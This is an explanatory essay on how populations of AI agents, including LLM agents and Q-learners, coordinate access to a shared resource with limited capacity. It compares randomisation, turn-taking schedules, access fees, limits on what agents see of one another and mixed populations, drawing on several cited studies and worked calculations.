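Mori and Johnson suggest having the language model reason and a separate random step carry out the decision. With four agents and a capacity of two, capacity-matching randomisation would cut their larger models' overload rate from 72.5% to 31.25%.

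Limiting requests this way leaves some capacity unused, but the unused share shrinks as the population grows. Suppose a designer accepts overloads in about 5% of rounds. Four agents sharing a capacity of two can then each request access only a quarter of the time, so average demand is half of capacity. One hundred agents sharing a capacity of 60 can each request access 52% of the time, so average demand is 87% of capacity.

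Language models already pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Raising the temperature can't replace a random draw, because temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities regardless of C/N. Mori and Johnson's agents ran at a temperature of 0.7 or at the default setting, and still overloaded the resource. If a model picks "go" over "stay" with probability 0.95 at a temperature of 1, it does so with probability 0.985 at 0.7 and 0.81 at 2. No temperature takes that probability below one half, so it can never reach the 2/7 that suits seven devices and two charging points. In a model that reasons before it answers, sampling also varies the reasoning, but this doesn't steer the probability towards C/N either.

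### Taking turns

A schedule can avoid both overloads and unused places. For example, if four agents share a resource with a capacity of two, agents 1 and 2 can request access in odd rounds and agents 3 and 4 in even rounds. Demand then equals capacity in every round, and each agent gets access half the time. Under capacity-matching randomisation, the same agents would sometimes overload the resource and would leave an average of 0.375 places unused per round.

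Each agent needs to know its own number, the capacity, the population size and the current round. If agent 1 miscounts by even one round, demand alternates between one and three, and the overload rate is 50%, which is worse than with random choice. A turn is also wasted if the agent doesn't need it.

The payoff rule affects whether agents keep to the schedule. Under the +1/−1 rule, an agent loses a point whether it waits its turn or joins in and causes an overload, so it does no worse by breaking the schedule. If staying away scores zero instead, the schedule is self-sustaining, because an agent that breaks it does worse than one that waits.

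Simple learners don't seem to find such schedules on their own. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had between two and ten agents race repeatedly for one prize. At each step of a race, an agent could move or wait. An agent that arrived alone got 100 points, agents that tied each got a small share, and nobody got anything if all the agents arrived together.

The usual measures of fairness compare totals, so they can't detect turn-taking. If one of two agents wins the first 50 races and the other wins the next 50, their totals are as equal as if they had alternated. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead look at every run of n consecutive races, where n is the number of agents. Their main measure scores each run as

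(f/τ)² × (sum of n − Y over the n races) / (n(n − 1))

where f is the number of different agents that reached the prize, τ is the total number of arrivals and Y is the number of arrivals in a given race. The first part falls when the same agents keep arriving and the second falls when agents tie. Perfect alternation scores 1, while the pair that swapped only once scores 0.26.

The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The table shows results for learners that could see who had won the previous race. The baseline agents move or wait at random.

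| Agents | Learners' score | Random agents' score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The learners did worse than random agents at every population size. Ten learners scored the same as a group in which about 2.2 agents alternated perfectly and the rest never arrived, while ten random agents scored the same as a group with about 3.3 agents alternating perfectly. Yet in the group of five learners, the one with the lowest total reward received 96% as much as the one with the highest, which looks almost perfectly fair.

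Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the learners fail partly because the reward for letting another agent win comes several races later. More advanced learners might do better, although a small neural network tried with three agents did not. Pairs of people have sometimes learned to alternate almost perfectly in a related game where each could see the other approaching. A designer who wants simple learners to take turns should probably give them a schedule.

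The measure counts any shared round as a tie, so it would need changing for larger capacities. As it stands, it would give the perfect four-agent schedule above a score of only 0.17.

### Charging for access

Polenakis and colleagues turn the El Farol bar into a player that sets prices. Customers weigh the price against the crowd they expect. The bar learns from attendance how customers respond, and tries to maximise its long-run profit without exceeding capacity or going bankrupt. The paper describes this model but doesn't simulate it, so it reports no improvement over a baseline. It also assumes that both the bar's and the customers' learning settles down.

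Charging a fee for each request could reduce overloads. Suppose four agents share a capacity of two, and access is worth +1 within capacity, −1 in an overload and 0 for an agent that stays away. Without a fee, in the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, each requests access half the time and the overload rate is 31.25%. The agents' average gain is zero because losses from overloads cancel the gains from access. A fee of 0.69 per request lowers the request rate to a quarter and the overload rate to 5%. The agents' average gain is still zero, because the benefit of less crowding goes to the provider, which collects about 0.69 per round.

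Polenakis and colleagues warn that a bar with market power might charge more than it needs to and turn away people it had room for, and that price-sensitive customers could lose access. The calculation also assumes that agents respond to incentives. The simulated commuters who stayed on a crowded road when switching would have saved them over an hour might also ignore a fee.

Customers in this model see who else is at the bar only when they go. Polenakis and colleagues note that customers may therefore learn mostly about quieter nights, but don't examine whether limiting observation in this way would steady attendance.

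### Choosing who sees whom

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested limited observation. Ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, played an El Farol game for 20 rounds, with 12 runs per setting. An agent that went to the bar scored 10 if at most six agents went and −2 otherwise, while an agent that stayed home scored 1. Every agent knew the previous round's attendance. Ilami and Heydari then added links that each let one agent see another's past choices.

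The table shows the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. Ilami and Heydari compared the networks with one another. The calculated rows add outside benchmarks derived from the payoff rule.

| Arrangement | Group's total payoff |
|---|---|
| No links | 192 |
| 25 random links | 196 |
| 70 random links | 154 |
| All 90 links | 125 |
| 40 links, centred on a few hubs | 163 |
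| 40 links, well mixed | 151 |
| 40 links, the same number for each agent | 124 |
| 40 links, two clusters and a bridge | 110 |
| Everyone always stays at home (calculated) | 128 |
| Each agent goes with probability 0.6 (calculated) | 375 |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin (calculated) | 510 |
| Exactly six agents go (calculated) | 821 |

Agents who were shown everything earned about a third less than they did with no links, and were no better off than if they had all stayed at home. At 40 links, the arrangement of the links also mattered. The gap between hubs and two clusters is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between hubs and the well-mixed network could be. Even with hubs, agents did worse than with no links.

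Hiding information limited the damage but didn't solve the problem. Agents flipping coins would have earned 2.6 times as much as the best network. This may be partly because Ilami and Heydari told agents in the prompt that going was usually the better choice, wording they chose because it made attendance swing.

Agents tended to avoid what the agents they observed had just done. More links plausibly did harm by giving them more of the same evidence to react to at once. The study covers only one model and one congestion game. In two of its other games, where agents gained by agreeing or by learning from one another's discoveries, more links helped, so limiting what agents see of one another can hinder other work they do together. Warning only some of the commuters and hiding identity labels had benefits similar to those of limiting links, also without changing the model.

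### Mixing ways of learning

A designer can also change how some agents learn, rather than what they see. In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in a minority game with 301 agents and a memory of three rounds. Some were standard agents with two lookup tables each, and the others were Q-learners. The baseline for comparison is agents choosing by coin flip.

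A population made up only of Q-learners had lower variance than one that chose by coin flip. Replacing some Q-learners with standard agents reduced the variance further, until standard agents made up about 73% of the population. Above that share, the variance rose sharply.

When standard agents were few, most Q-learners formed two equal camps, each nearly always choosing its own side. The remaining Q-learners favoured whichever side had been winning, which tended to put them opposite the standard agents. As the share of standard agents grew, so did this last group, and it became an anticrowd to the standard agents.

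A rough calculation suggests why the benefit ends where it does. In a crowded minority game, standard agents with two strategies can surge until about 75% of them are on one side. If they make up a share c of the population and all the Q-learners choose the other side, the two sides balance when

0.75c = 0.25c + (1 − c)

which gives c = 2/3, not far from 73%. Above that share, there are too few Q-learners to offset a full surge.

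This stability disadvantages the Q-learners that follow the recent winner, which earn less than those in the two fixed camps. The best proportion is specific to this game, and the benefit disappears abruptly if a designer exceeds it.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sacrifice in a population of only Q-learners. With a moderate amount of random exploration, nearly all agents settle on fixed choices and one keeps switching, which helps every agent but itself. With too much exploration, the population does worse than if each agent chose by coin flip. The review also describes a rule that adjusts the probability of each choice directly. Under that rule, each agent behaves almost randomly, but the agents' choices offset one another slightly and demand stays steady without fixed roles.

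Two older results show that adding better learners doesn't always help. Galla and De Martino (2007), in *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, found that any fixed share of agents with the "optimal" learning rule, however small, guarantees that an "efficient" state exists, meaning one where past results don't predict the next winner. In the standard game, demand can still swing violently in that state. In the simulations of *Quantifying a certain advantage law*, even a low share of players that never lose made the whole population do worse than if it had chosen by coin toss.

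### Whether to mix different models

The argument for mixing language models is that similar agents crowd together. Mori and Johnson cite crowd-anticrowd theory to support the view that differences between agents do more to make a population efficient than each agent's sophistication does. In Johnson's experiment, however, diverse models increased overload when the resource was scarce.

Both can be right, because the effect depends on what the mixture replaces. The next table gives calculated overload rates for four agents that choose independently.

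| Request rates of the four agents | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 65.6% |
| All 10% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| All 50% | 68.8% | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Two at 90%, two at 10% | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0.8% |

At every capacity, the mixture produces less overload than four eager agents and more than four cautious ones. The fairest comparison is with four agents at 50%, since average demand is two in both cases. Compared with them, the mixture halves the overload rate at a capacity of two but raises it at a capacity of one, because steady differences between agents make demand vary less.

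Johnson's result under scarcity is therefore expected from diverse agents that request access too often on average. It supports lowering average demand before mixing models, but it is weak evidence against diversity itself. The table omits the main argument for diversity, which is that different models may make the same choice at the same time less often.

How much a single agent benefits from being different also depends on the number of possible strategies relative to the population. According to *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, agents do best with strategies as unlike everyone else's as possible only when that number is large. When it is small, agents do best if their own strategies resemble one another, whatever strategies the others hold.

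An experiment that could settle the dispute would keep the population, capacity, payoff rule, prompts, temperature and information the same in every group. It would compare each mixture with single-model groups for every model in the mixture, since a comparison with only the model that requests the resource most often would exaggerate the benefit of mixing. It would also match the average request rates, or at least report the full distribution of demand. It would test capacities both below and above average demand, because mixing may help in one case and hurt in the other.
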